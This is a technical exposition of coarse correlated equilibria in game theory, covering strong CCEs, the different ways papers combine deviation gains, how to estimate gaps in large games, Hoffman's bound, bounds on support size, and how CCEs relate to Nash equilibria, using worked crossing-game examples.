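If every deviation gain is negative, the distribution satisfies the CCE conditions with slack. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated*, call σ an ε-strong CCE if every player's deviation gain is at most −ε, meaning that every fixed deviation lowers the deviator's expected payoff by at least ε. Their definition allows ε = 0, but an ε-strong CCE is then just an ordinary CCE, so the term is informative only when ε is positive.

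The traffic light's distribution is a 1/2-strong CCE, and no distribution in the crossing game is stronger. Always stopping guarantees a driver 0, so driver 1 can lose at most y by staying out and driver 2 can lose at most x. x and y add up to at most 1, so they cannot both be more than 1/2. Marris and colleagues find that an even split between the two one-car outcomes is the strictest correlated equilibrium of their traffic-light game, which has the same mixed equilibrium as the crossing game.

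The set of ε-CCEs grows as ε increases, and ε can be negative. At ε = −1/2, the set contains only the traffic light's distribution. At ε = 0, it is the polytope of all CCEs, which has five vertices. At ε = 10, it contains every joint distribution, because the largest possible gain from deviating is 10, for a driver who always crashes and could have stopped instead.

Anagnostides and colleagues also give an example with three actions per player. The payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first.

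| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | −1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, player 1's expected payoff is 1/4 and player 2's is 1/3. Anagnostides and colleagues had both players use a learning algorithm for 1,000 rounds and averaged the joint distributions over those rounds.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
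|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.1594 | 0.1778 | 0.0048 |
| **Middle** | 0.0029 | 0.1614 | 0.1607 |
| **Bottom** | 0.1642 | 0.0075 | 0.1613 |

More than 98% of the probability is on the six outcomes in which one player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Player 1 expects 0.4793 from committing and at most 0.3268 from a fixed action, so player 1's gain from deviating is −0.1525. Player 2 expects 0.5027 from committing and at most 0.3420 from a fixed action, for a gain of about −0.1607. The strength is the smaller of the two losses, so this is a 0.1525-strong CCE. The gains are negative because the players' actions are correlated. If player 1 drew actions from the same marginal, independently of player 2, the expected payoff would be only about 0.227, and player 1 would gain about 0.1 by switching to Bottom.

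Using a linear programming solver, they found that the strongest CCE of this game has a strength of about 0.2083. We can derive the same limit by hand. The players' payoffs add up to at most 1. Whatever the marginals are, player 1 has a fixed action worth at least 1/4, and player 2 has one worth at least 1/3. The two players' losses from staying out therefore add up to at most 1 − 1/4 − 1/3 = 5/12, so the smaller loss is at most 5/24, or about 0.2083.

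Some games, including all two-player zero-sum games, have no strong CCE. In a zero-sum game, one player's payoff is always the negative of the other's. Let r be player 1's expected payoff if both players drew their actions independently from their marginals under σ. Against player 2's marginal, some fixed action gives player 1 at least r. Likewise, some fixed action gives player 2 at least −r against player 1's marginal. The best deviation payoffs therefore add up to at least 0, while the commitment payoffs add up to exactly 0, so the two gains cannot both be negative. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, no mediator can ensure that both players would do strictly worse by staying out.

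Anagnostides and colleagues argue that a strong CCE is more self-enforcing than an ordinary one, and therefore more likely to occur. This is reasonable if players decide whether to follow their recommendations before hearing them, but even in a strong CCE, a player may want to deviate after hearing one. For example, Skyrms's traffic light with a yellow phase is a 1/3-strong CCE, but a driver who sees yellow would rather go.

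### How papers combine the gains

Each player has a deviation gain, and authors combine these gains into a single number in different ways. Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning*, take the largest gain and do not replace negative values with zero:

max_i δ_i(σ).

This keeps information about strength. The traffic light scores −1/2 instead of 0, and generally a score of −ε identifies an ε-strong CCE. The April 2025 text mistakenly describes a joint distribution as a CCE if and only if this number is "non-negative", when it should be "non-positive". Under the printed condition, the independent coins, which score 2.25, would be a CCE, and the traffic light would not.

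Anthony and colleagues instead set each negative gain to zero and then add up the results. They call this measure CCEDist:

CCEDist(σ) = Σ_i max(0, δ_i(σ)).

They distinguish it from the ε of an ε-CCE, which they define by the largest gain. Marris and colleagues use the same clipped sum but call it the CCE gap, as do Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024) in *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. Liu and colleagues' definition of an ε-CCE limits each player's gain to ε, and their algorithm stops when the largest gain falls below a threshold, but the gap they report is the sum. A reported gap of 0.3 could therefore belong to a 0.1-CCE, for example if three players could each gain 0.1.

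The clipping has to come before the addition. Suppose a badly faulty light favours driver 2 and produces the following distribution.

| | Driver 2: Stop | Driver 2: Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: Stop** | 0 | 0.90 |
| **Driver 1: Go** | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Driver 1 expects 0.06 − 0.40 = −0.34 from committing and 0 from always stopping, so driver 1's gain is 0.34. Driver 2 expects 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 from committing, 0 from always stopping, and 1 − 11 × 0.10 = −0.10 from always going, so driver 2's gain is 0 − 0.50 = −0.50. The next table compares the measures.

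| | Traffic light | Faulty light favouring driver 2 | Independent coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1's gain | −0.50 | 0.34 | 2.25 |
| Driver 2's gain | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2.25 |
| Largest gain (Sychrovský and colleagues) | −0.50 | 0.34 | 2.25 |
| CCE gap as defined above | 0 | 0.34 | 2.25 |
| Clipped sum (Anthony, Marris, Liu and colleagues) | 0 | 0.34 | 4.50 |
| Unclipped sum | −1.00 | −0.16 | 4.50 |
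| Is it a CCE? | Yes | No | No |

The unclipped sum is negative for the faulty light even though driver 1 wants to stay out, because driver 2's loss outweighs driver 1's gain. Raising the negative total to zero would not help, because a CCE also gives zero. In the clipped sum, one player's loss cannot offset another's gain. Marris and colleagues prove that the clipped sum is zero exactly when σ is a CCE. Every term is at least zero, so the sum is zero only if every term is, which means that no player has a positive gain. For Nash equilibria, they use the unclipped sum, which is safe because players who act independently never have negative gains.

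In a game with n players, the clipped sum and the CCE gap limit each other:

CCE gap ≤ clipped sum ≤ n × CCE gap.

The clipped sum equals the gap when at most one player has a positive gain, as with the faulty light. It is n times the gap when all the gains are equal and positive, as with the coins. Anthony and colleagues tested a sampling-based algorithm on versions of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide coins among several fields and try to win the most fields. The algorithm reached a CCEDist of 0.3 or less in the versions with four and five players. A CCEDist of exactly 0.3 with five players could mean that each player can gain 0.06 or that one player can gain 0.3.

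The gap and the clipped sum are zero at the same distributions, but they can rank other distributions differently. If three players can each gain 1 by deviating, the gap is 1 and the clipped sum is 3. If one player can gain 2 and the others nothing, the gap and the clipped sum are both 2. The first distribution is therefore closer to equilibrium as measured by the gap, but farther from it as measured by the clipped sum.

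Marris and colleagues describe two definitions of an approximate correlated equilibrium (CE), so the meaning of ε also depends on which one is used. Under the first, a player who has heard a recommendation can gain at most ε by switching actions. Averaging over the recommendations shows that every such distribution is an ε-CCE. The second, which is easier to compute with, multiplies each gain by the probability of the recommendation before comparing it with ε. A player who commits to one action in advance gains the sum of these weighted gains, which could be as large as (k − 1)ε for a player with k actions.

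### The gap depends on payoff units

Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs changes the deviation payoff and the commitment payoff by the same amount, so the gain stays the same. Multiplying the payoffs by a positive number multiplies the gain by that number. For example, the faulty light at the crossing has a gap of 0.34 if payoffs are in dollars and 34 if they are in cents, although the drivers' incentives are the same.

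The units can also differ between players. If we express only driver 1's payoffs in cents, the independent coins give driver 1 a gain of 225 and driver 2 a gain of 2.25. The CCE gap is then 225, and the clipped sum is 227.25, so driver 1 almost entirely determines both. Whether σ is an exact CCE does not depend on the units, because rescaling never changes the sign of a gain. For approximate equilibria, Marris and colleagues allow each player a separate tolerance ε_i. They prove that their method selects the same equilibrium when a player's payoffs and tolerance are rescaled together.

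Anagnostides and colleagues note that an additive ε means little unless the payoffs are normalised, so they limit the size of the payoffs in their games. A common choice is to divide the gap by the range of possible payoffs, but one very bad outcome can then make the gap small, even if that outcome would not occur whether a player commits or deviates. Suppose both drivers in the crossing game always stop. Each could gain 1 by always going, so the gap is 1. Payoffs range from −10 to 1, and dividing by 11 gives a normalised gap of about 0.09. If the payoff from a crash were −1,000 instead of −10, the normalised gap would be about 0.001, although a driver who deviated would still meet a stopped car and gain 1.

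### Estimating the gap in large games

Computing the gap exactly means finding each player's best fixed action. This is easy when there are only a few actions, but in a game played over many moves, a fixed action is a policy, a complete rule for what to do in every situation. Anthony and colleagues estimate that Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of moves per turn. Marris and colleagues could compute exact gaps because they used small poker, trading and bargaining games, in which a computer can work through every possible course of play.

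In larger games, researchers train a policy for one player while the others follow σ_-i. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error. They then subtract the commitment payoff from the trained policy's expected payoff. The trained policy cannot do better than the best response, so

estimated gain ≤ δ_i(σ).

The estimate is too low by the difference between the best response's payoff and the trained policy's. Apart from sampling error, a positive estimate proves that σ is not a CCE, but σ may also fail to be one when the estimate is zero or less. With the faulty light that favours driver 2, for example, a researcher who tested only the policy of always going would find that driver 1 gets −9.34 by deviating and −0.34 by committing. The estimated gain would be −9, even though driver 1 could gain 0.34 by always stopping.

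Sampling error can make the estimate too high or too low. Driver 1's payoff under the faulty light is usually 0 but occasionally −10, with a standard deviation of about 2. An average over 100 simulated crossings therefore has a standard error of about 0.2, which is large compared with a gain of 0.34. With 10,000 crossings, the standard error is about 0.02.

Anthony and colleagues showed in Diplomacy how much an estimate can depend on the quality of the response. They measured exploitability, the margin by which an adversary beats six independent copies of the same policy. Their adversary samples what the opponents might do on a turn, then picks the move that does best on average against those samples. The measured exploitability of one agent rose from 0.008 with one sample to 0.063 with two and 0.129 with four, each with an uncertainty of about 0.01, because the adversary improved while the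 agent stayed the same. These numbers are not CCE gaps, because the six copies acted independently, but a weak response makes estimates of both measures too low.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar check on a CCE in capture-the-flag, a video game for two teams of two. Each player sees only part of the map, and a team scores 10 for capturing the opponents' flag and loses 10 when the opponents capture theirs. Their algorithm builds up a collection of policies over several iterations, each time computing a CCE of a restricted game in which players can use only the policies found so far. Any gain from deviating in the full game must therefore come from a policy not yet in the collection.

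Liu and colleagues looked for such gains by training new policies against each iteration's CCE. Some policies started from scratch, while others reused the vision and memory parts of an already trained network. The researchers trained each kind six times and kept the best result. The expected payoff from committing was zero, so any positive return was an estimated gain.

| | Policies trained from scratch | Partly pre-trained policies |
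|---|---|---|
| Last iteration with an estimated gain | 3 | 5 |

Judging by the policies trained from scratch, the players appeared to have reached a CCE at iterations 4 and 5, but the partly pre-trained policies found profitable deviations from the same joint distributions. Choosing the best run also mattered, because on average over the six runs, the new policies already struggled to find a gain at iteration 5.

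Neither kind of policy achieved a gain at iteration 6, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the players were close to a CCE. Their algorithm also approached a CCE in six smaller games where they could compute the gap exactly, which makes this conclusion more plausible. But the capture-the-flag result gives no upper limit on the gap. A better-trained policy might still have achieved a gain at iteration 6, as the partly pre-trained policies did at iterations 4 and 5.

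## Does a small CCE gap mean an exact equilibrium is near?

A joint distribution can be close to a CCE in two senses. The players may have little incentive to deviate from it, as measured by the CCE gap, or it may give every action profile nearly the same probability as an exact CCE does. Authors do not always say which sense they mean, but Anagnostides and colleagues explain in a footnote that they call play close to a Nash equilibrium when the incentive to deviate is small.

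For the second sense we need a distance between joint distributions. A common choice is the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability we would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

d(σ, τ) = ½ Σ_a |σ(a) − τ(a)|.

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no action profile. In the crossing example, the distance between the traffic light and the two independent coins is 1/2.

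### A distribution near a CCE has a small gap

Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and σ is at distance d from some CCE τ. Take any player i and fixed action b_i, and let R(a) = u_i(b_i, a_-i) − u_i(a) be what the player would gain by playing b_i in profile a. The average of R under τ is at most 0, because τ is a CCE. R always lies between −1 and 1, so moving an amount d of probability between profiles changes its average by at most 2d. The average under σ is therefore at most 2d. This holds for every player and every action, so

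CCE gap(σ) ≤ 2d.

The factor of 2 is the best possible. Suppose player 1 gets 1 for correctly guessing which way player 2 turns, and player 2 always gets 0. If player 1 always guesses left and player 2 turns left half the time, this is a CCE. If player 2 instead turns left with probability 1/2 − d, player 1 is correct with probability 1/2 − d, but would be correct with probability 1/2 + d by always guessing right. The distribution has moved by d and the gap is 2d.

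### Hoffman's bound

The other direction is harder. The CCEs of a game are the solutions of a system of linear inequalities, and the gap is the largest amount by which σ violates one of them. Hoffman (1952), in *On Approximate Solutions of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, proved that a point that almost satisfies such a system is close to a solution. If the system Ax ≤ b has any solution, there is a constant c such that every point x has a solution x₀ with

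distance from x to x₀ ≤ c × (size of the violations at x).

The proof starts from the solution x₀ nearest to x. Only the inequalities that hold with equality at x₀ affect whether it is the nearest, so we can ignore the rest. For each possible set of these inequalities, the ratio of violation to distance has a positive minimum. There are finitely many such sets, so the smallest of these minimums is also positive, and c is its reciprocal.

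Every joint distribution σ has nonnegative probabilities that sum to 1, so the only constraints it can violate are the CCE inequalities. Every finite game has a CCE, so some joint distribution satisfies all the constraints. Hoffman's theorem then gives a constant K for each game such that every σ is within K × CCE gap(σ) of an exact CCE.

In the crossing game we can find the smallest such K by hand. As before, w, x, y and z are the probabilities that both drivers stop, only driver 2 goes, only driver 1 goes, and both crash. The gap g is the largest of 10z − y, 10z − x, w − 10x and w − 10y, or zero if all four are negative. Suppose we take g/11 of probability from "both stop" and g/11 from "crash", and divide the total equally between the two outcomes where only one driver goes. Each of the four expressions falls by exactly g, so the result is a CCE at distance 2g/11. If "both stop" or "crash"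 has probability less than g/11, we can take all of it and make up the difference from the other, still moving no more than 2g/11 in total.

No smaller constant works. Suppose the drivers both stop with probability 10/11 and crash with probability 1/11, which gives a gap of 10/11. In every CCE of the game, exactly one driver goes with probability at least 20/121. That never happens under this distribution, so its distance to the nearest CCE is at least 20/121, which is 2/11 of the gap.

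In larger games the constant is hard to compute. Hoffman called his estimates unsatisfactory because they took too much computation except in special cases. *New characterizations of Hoffman constants for systems of linear constraints* (2019) expresses the sharpest constant as a maximum over sets of inequalities. *An algorithm to compute the Hoffman constant* (2018) gives a combinatorial method. It also covers systems where some conditions are easy to satisfy, as the conditions on probabilities are here.

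The theorem is useful even when c is unknown. Hoffman pointed out that any computation that drives the violations to zero must approach the set of solutions, and gave a method for solving games as an example. Likewise, if an algorithm drives the CCE gap of a fixed game to zero, its output approaches the set of exact CCEs.

### The constant can be arbitrarily large

Suppose a player has two actions, Good and Bad, and the payoff from Good is always η higher. Good strictly dominates Bad, so it has probability 1 in every CCE. If the player always plays Bad, the gap is η, but the distance to every CCE is 1. The constant for this game is therefore at least 1/η. If η is 0.001, a gap of 0.001 allows a distance of 1, the largest possible, whereas in the crossing game the same gap means a distance of at most 0.00018.

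Rescaling payoffs does not solve this, because we could add a second player who decides whether the first gets a bonus of 1 − η. The first player's payoffs then range from 0 to 1, but the advantage of Good over Bad is still η.

The players' payoffs in an approximate equilibrium can also be very different from those in any exact equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a game with a single Nash equilibrium, (A, C), in which (B, D) is an approximate equilibrium with very different rewards. The following payoffs have this structure.

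| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.01 |

Player 2 always does better with C than with D, and player 1's best response to C is A, so (A, C) is also the only CCE. It gives each player a payoff of 1. At (B, D), player 2 could gain 0.01 by switching to C and player 1 could gain nothing, so the gap is 0.01. But each player's payoff there is 0.01, a hundredth of their payoff at the exact equilibrium.

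### Nash equilibria have no linear bound

For Nash equilibria, even a constant that depends on the game may not exist. Hoffman's theorem does not apply because the conditions that define a Nash equilibrium involve products of the players' probabilities, and the set of Nash equilibria is not in general a polytope. In the crossing game, for example, the set is three separate points.

Suppose two drivers crash if both go, and each loses 1 in a crash and gets 0 otherwise. Independent strategies form a Nash equilibrium only if at least one driver never goes. If each driver goes with probability s, they crash with probability s², and either could gain s² by always stopping. To reach a Nash equilibrium, one driver's probability of going has to fall from s to 0, so the distance is s. To reach a CCE, we only need to move the crash probability, s², to another outcome.

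| Each driver goes with probability | Gap | Distance to nearest CCE | Distance to nearest Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The distance to a Nash equilibrium is the square root of the gap, so no fixed multiple of the gap can bound it. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (2010) also gives a square-root bound for one family of games, in which every Δ²-Nash equilibrium is within 4Δ of an exact one.

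In a fixed finite game, a strategy profile's distance to the set of Nash equilibria goes to zero as its Nash gap does, because any limit of approximate equilibria whose gaps shrink to zero is an exact equilibrium. But for any given ε, an ε-equilibrium may be far from every exact one. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) warns that finding an ε-equilibrium is therefore not necessarily a step toward finding an exact one.

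*Simple approximate equilibria in games with many players* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2017) gives an example. Pairs of players play matching pennies, in which one wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Many observers each watch a different half of these players. Observers can take a safe payoff of 0.5, or bet that close to half of the players they watch will play heads, which pays 1 if right and 0 if wrong. In the only Nash equilibrium, the matching-pennies players toss fair coins and every observer bets.

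Suppose players can only use probabilities that are multiples of 1/k, where k is odd, so nobody can toss a fair coin. Everyone in the pairs must lean slightly toward heads or tails, and some observer is watching a group whose members all lean the same way. If k is small compared with the number of players, these small biases add up, and that observer would almost certainly lose the bet. In any 0.1-Nash equilibrium that uses only these probabilities, that observer bets with probability below 0.22, compared with 1 in the exact equilibrium.

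### How few action profiles can an approximate CCE use?

Because an ε-CCE can be far from every exact CCE, it can be much simpler. One measure of simplicity is the size of the support, the number of action profiles with positive probability. A mediator needs to list only these profiles.

*Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria* (Babichenko, Barman and Peretz, 2013) uses a game in which player 1 tries to match player 2's action and player 2 tries to avoid a match. This is like hide-and-seek, say with 1,000 hiding places, where the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. In an exact CCE, the seeker must win at least as often as by always checking the hider's most likely place, and no more often than if the hider always chose the place the seeker checks least. Both conditions hold only if each player uses all 1,000 places equally often, so the equilibrium's support has at least 1,000 action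 profiles.

A 0.1-CCE needs only ten of the 1,000 places. The mediator picks one of the first ten at random for the hider and sends the seeker to the next place, or to the first if the hider is in the tenth. The hider always wins, so only the seeker could gain by deviating. The seeker would win a tenth of the time by always checking the same one of the ten places, so the gap is 0.1. The distance to every exact CCE is still at least 0.99, because the hider never uses the other 990 places.

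Babichenko and colleagues prove that something similar is possible in every game. If there are n players with m actions each, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then for every whole number

k > 2(ln m + ln n)/ε²

there is a list of k action profiles, possibly with repeats, such that picking one uniformly at random is an ε-CCE. The proof has three steps.

1. Take an exact CCE σ and draw k profiles from it independently. For a player i and a fixed action b_i, the gain R(a) from playing b_i instead lies between −1 and 1, and its average under σ is at most 0.
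2. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded draws is likely to stray from its expected value. Here, the probability that the average gain over the k sampled profiles is ε or more is at most e^(−kε²/2).
3. There are nm combinations of a player and an action. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of them has an average gain of ε or more is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, nm × e^(−kε²/2). This is less than 1 when k exceeds the bound above, so at least one possible sample has no such combination. That sample is an ε-CCE.

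With ten players, ten actions each and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 921.03, so 922 of the ten billion profiles suffice. The proof guarantees only about a 0.5% chance that a given sample of that size works. With 1,060 profiles the chance is at least one half, so someone who can sample from an exact CCE and check the result needs at most two attempts on average.

Such a small game also has an exact CCE with at most nm + 1 = 101 profiles, so the theorem does not give the shortest list here. It gives a shorter list in larger games because the length of its list grows only with the logarithms of n and m. With 1,000 players and 1,000 actions each, the list has 2,764 profiles, while the bound for exact CCEs is 1,000,001.

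The same proof works less well for CEs, because it has to cover m^m modification rules per player instead of m fixed actions. Babichenko and colleagues show that the larger number matters by adding an irrelevant label from 1 to m to matching pennies. The mediator tells both players the same random label and tosses a separate fair coin for each player. In a sample of m profiles, about 37% of the labels appear exactly once, and a player who hears one of those labels knows what the opponent will do. This does not affect the CCE gap, because there players have to commit before hearing the label.

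By choosing more carefully what to sample from, Babichenko and colleagues still obtain approximate CEs whose support grows with powers of logarithms. *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for two players with N actions each, the worst-case support size for an ε-CE is of order (log N)²/ε⁴. For an ε-CCE it is only of order log N/ε².

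### Lower bounds on the support

The two-player lower bound for CCEs comes from zero-sum games. If σ is an ε-CCE of such a game, each player's marginal strategy guarantees a payoff within 2ε of the best that player can guarantee. Klein and Young show in *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* that in some games, strategies this good must use on the order of log N/ε² actions. Since σ must include at least as many profiles as either marginal has actions, the same lower bound applies to the number of profiles in σ.

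Babichenko and colleagues left open whether the support also has to grow with the number of players. Arieli and Babichenko showed that it does for ε below 1/4. They constructed a game with n players and two actions per player, in which switching actions always turns a win into a loss or a loss into a win. Any player can therefore secure an expected payoff of 1/2 by tossing a coin. But for every distribution on fewer than ¼ log₂ n profiles, some player wins at most a quarter of the time, so that player would gain at least 1/4 by deviating.

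The number of players matters only because the definition limits every player's gain. Arieli and Babichenko show that a support of constant size is enough for an approximate CE if a small share of the players can gain more. The sampling proof gives a simple version of this result for CCEs. The expected share of players who could gain ε or more is at most m × e^(−kε²/2). With m = 10 actions and ε = 0.1, there is therefore a list of k = 1,382 profiles for which at least 99% of the players can't gain 0.1 or more, however many players there are.

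Balko, Grebík and colleagues (2026), in *Bolzano*, prove a lower bound that also includes ε. They treat the dependence on n as still open, although the 2017 result had already established it, so what their bound adds is the dependence on ε. For some constant C and every ε between 0 and 1/2, there are arbitrarily large two-action games in which a uniform list of k profiles can be an ε-CCE only if

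k ≥ C log n/(ε² log(1/ε)).

The sampling theorem's upper bound for two actions is 2(ln 2 + ln n)/ε², so the upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant factor and a factor of log(1/ε).

The game has s groups of s − 1 players, and each player chooses +1 or −1. For each pair of groups, one player from each group bets on the product of all the actions in both groups. One wins if the product is +1, and the other wins if it is −1. Either can reverse the result by switching actions, so however the others play, one of that player's two fixed actions wins at least half the time. In an ε-CCE, the average product must therefore be within 2ε of zero.

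For each group, the products of its members' actions in the k profiles form a list of k signs. Any two of these s lists must agree in close to half of their positions, which limits how many lists of a given length there can be. Balko and colleagues give a sphere-packing argument showing that k must grow with log s, and they cite earlier work for the factor in ε. The game has n = s(s − 1) players, so log s is at least half of log n.

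The proof came from Bolzano, an open-source system in which several language models work on a problem in parallel while another checks their work and records the results that pass. A human researcher suggested the direction. Bolzano established the dependence on n in the first of four rounds and spent the other three improving the dependence on ε. Balko and colleagues classify the result as essentially autonomous.

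## Why is every Nash equilibrium a CCE, and when does the converse hold?

In *Setting and equilibria*, Farina (2024) describes a Nash equilibrium as a CCE that is a product distribution. This means that every Nash equilibrium generates a CCE, and that every CCE that is a product distribution comes from a Nash equilibrium. We can prove both claims for exact and approximate equilibria at once by letting each player gain up to ε from deviating, with ε = 0 as the exact case.

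### From Nash equilibrium to CCE

Let s be a profile of mixed strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, and let σ be the product distribution that s generates. For every player i and every fixed action b_i,

u_i(b_i, s_-i) ≤ u_i(s) + ε.

Both payoffs in this inequality also appear in the definition of an ε-CCE.

- u_i(s) is the commitment payoff, Σ_a σ(a) u_i(a), because σ(a) is the probability that the strategies in s produce the profile a.
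- u_i(b_i, s_-i) is the payoff from always playing b_i against σ_-i. To find σ_-i(a_-i), we add up σ(a) over player i's actions. Player i's own probabilities sum to 1, which leaves the product of the other players' probabilities. That product is how often the others play a_-i when they follow s.

Substituting both gives

Σ_{a_-i} σ_-i(a_-i) u_i(b_i, a_-i) ≤ Σ_a σ(a) u_i(a) + ε,

which is the condition for an ε-CCE. With ε = 0, every Nash equilibrium is a CCE.

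### From CCE to Nash equilibrium

Now suppose σ is an ε-CCE and also a product distribution. Its marginals σ_1, …, σ_n are mixed strategies, and because σ is a product, players who follow them independently reproduce σ exactly. We can therefore make the same two substitutions in reverse:

u_i(b_i, σ_-i) ≤ u_i(σ_1, …, σ_n) + ε.

Checking fixed actions is enough, as before, so the marginals are an ε-Nash equilibrium, and an exact one if ε = 0.

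A product distribution therefore satisfies the ε-CCE and ε-Nash conditions for the same values of ε. The CCE gap and the Nash gap are the smallest ε satisfying their respective conditions, so they are equal.

The converse requires independence because a correlated distribution differs from the product of its marginals. Each driver expects 1/2 under the traffic light but −2.25 under independent play with the same marginals, so the CCE inequality for the light does not determine whether those independent strategies are an equilibrium.

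### What independence does to the deviation gain

Let v_i(b_i) again be player i's expected payoff from always playing b_i against σ_-i. Under a product distribution, the commitment payoff is a weighted average of these values, as we saw, so the deviation gain is

δ_i(σ) = Σ_{a_i} σ_i(a_i) [max_{b_i} v_i(b_i) − v_i(a_i)].

Each bracket measures how far one action falls short of the best action, so it is never negative. If the gain is zero, then every action the player uses is a best response, which is the condition Nash derived for mixed equilibria.

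The gain itself cannot be negative, so no ε-strong CCE with ε above zero can be a Nash equilibrium.

If the gain is small but positive, the formula limits how often a player can use a bad action. An action with shortfall r adds σ_i(a_i) × r to the gain, so in an ε-Nash equilibrium its probability is at most ε/r. Suppose driver 2 always goes, while driver 1 stops 99% of the time and goes 1% of the time. Driver 1's expected payoff is −0.1, and always stopping would raise it to 0. Driver 2's expected payoff is 0.89 and cannot be improved, so the gap is 0.1. Going is 10 worse than stopping for driver 1, so the bound is 0.1/10 = 0.01, which is exactly the probability that driver 1 goes.

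Independence also removes the difference between a CCE and a CE. As Brandl points out, a recommendation under a product distribution does not change the distribution of the other players' actions. A player who applies a modification rule φ gains

Σ_{a_i} σ_i(a_i) [v_i(φ(a_i)) − v_i(a_i)],

which is at most δ_i(σ), because no v_i(φ(a_i)) exceeds the largest v_i(b_i). Reacting to recommendations is therefore never better than committing to the best fixed action, and a CCE that is a product distribution is automatically a CE.

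For approximate equilibria, this depends on how we define an ε-CE. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2022) limits the total gain from any modification rule to ε. With that definition, a product distribution is an ε-Nash equilibrium, an ε-CE and an ε-CCE for the same values of ε. If we instead limit the gain after each recommendation, the example with the 1% driver is a 0.1-Nash equilibrium but only a 10-CE, since driver 1 could gain 10 after hearing Go.

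The axioms for CCE lead to Nash equilibrium in a similar way. Strong and ordinary consequentialism differ only when two clones of an action carry different information, which cannot happen if players act independently. Brandl cites an earlier result by Brandl and Brandt that, among solution concepts that select only independent strategies and at least one profile in every game, only Nash equilibrium satisfies consistency, consequentialism and weak rationality. The axioms that single out CCE among correlated distributions include or imply all these conditions.

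### Mixtures of Nash equilibria

The traffic light's distribution is an even mixture of two Nash equilibria. Any mixture of Nash equilibria is a CCE, because each Nash equilibrium is a CCE and the set of CCEs is convex. If the components are only approximate equilibria, with gaps ε_k and weights w_k, averaging their inequalities shows that the gap of the mixture is at most Σ_k w_k ε_k.

The gain can be lower in the mixture than in any of its components. Each driver's gain is 0 in both pure equilibria of the crossing game but −1/2 under the light. A driver who stays out must choose one action without knowing which equilibrium the mediator has picked. The best fixed action has an expected payoff of 0, whereas a driver who knew the equilibrium could go when the other stops and stop when the other goes, for an expected payoff of 1/2.

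The same holds for any mixture of exact Nash equilibria. A player who commits always plays a best response to the others' strategies in the equilibrium the mediator has picked, so committing gives the same expected payoff as knowing the mediator's choice and best responding to it. The player's deviation gain is therefore minus the value of knowing this choice.

### CCEs that are not mixtures of Nash equilibria

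Barakat notes that mixtures of Nash equilibria need not include every CE, let alone every CCE. At one corner of the crossing game's polytope, for example, both drivers stop with probability 5/6, and each crosses alone with probability 1/12. This corner is not a Nash equilibrium, and a corner of a polytope is not a mixture of the polytope's other points, so no mixture of Nash equilibria produces it.

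In this case, the mediator has to keep each driver's recommendation private. A driver who hears Stop infers that the other is going with probability 1/11, and is indifferent between stopping and going. If both drivers could hear both recommendations, each would usually know that the other would stop, and would want to go. A mixture of Nash equilibria works even when the mediator publicly announces which equilibrium it has picked.

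Rock-paper-scissors has only one Nash equilibrium, so any mixture of its Nash equilibria is that same equilibrium, in which the players tie a third of the time. The uniform distribution over the six outcomes without ties is also a CCE, but it is not a mixture of Nash equilibria because the players never tie under it.

We can still write the distribution without ties as a mixture of product distributions, but those product distributions are not equilibria. The mediator picks Rock, Paper or Scissors for player 1 with equal probability, and player 2 then plays one of the other two actions with equal probability.

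| Player 1 plays | Player 2 tosses a coin between | Player 2's best response |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Paper and Scissors | Paper |
| Paper | Rock and Scissors | Scissors |
| Scissors | Rock and Paper | Rock |

In each row, player 2 could raise their expected payoff from 0 to 1 by playing the best response, but the best response is different in every row. Player 2 has to commit to one action for all three rows, and any action wins in one, loses in another and ties in the third, so the gains and losses cancel. The same is true for player 1.

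*On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria* (2023) uses such mixtures to measure how far a CCE is from independent play, which a Nash equilibrium requires. The paper calls a CCE k-sparse if it is an evenly weighted mixture of k product distributions, so a 1-sparse CCE is a Nash equilibrium. The traffic light's distribution is 2-sparse, and the one for rock-paper-scissors without ties is 3-sparse. The latter needs three product distributions because its probability table has rank 3, and a mixture of two has rank at most 2.

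This example also contradicts a remark by Sychrovský and colleagues that every CCE of a two-player zero-sum game is "marginalizable", meaning equivalent to a profile of independent strategies. No independent strategies produce the CCE of rock-paper-scissors in which ties never occur. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (2023) proves the correct statement, that the marginals of a CCE in a two-player zero-sum game form a Nash equilibrium.

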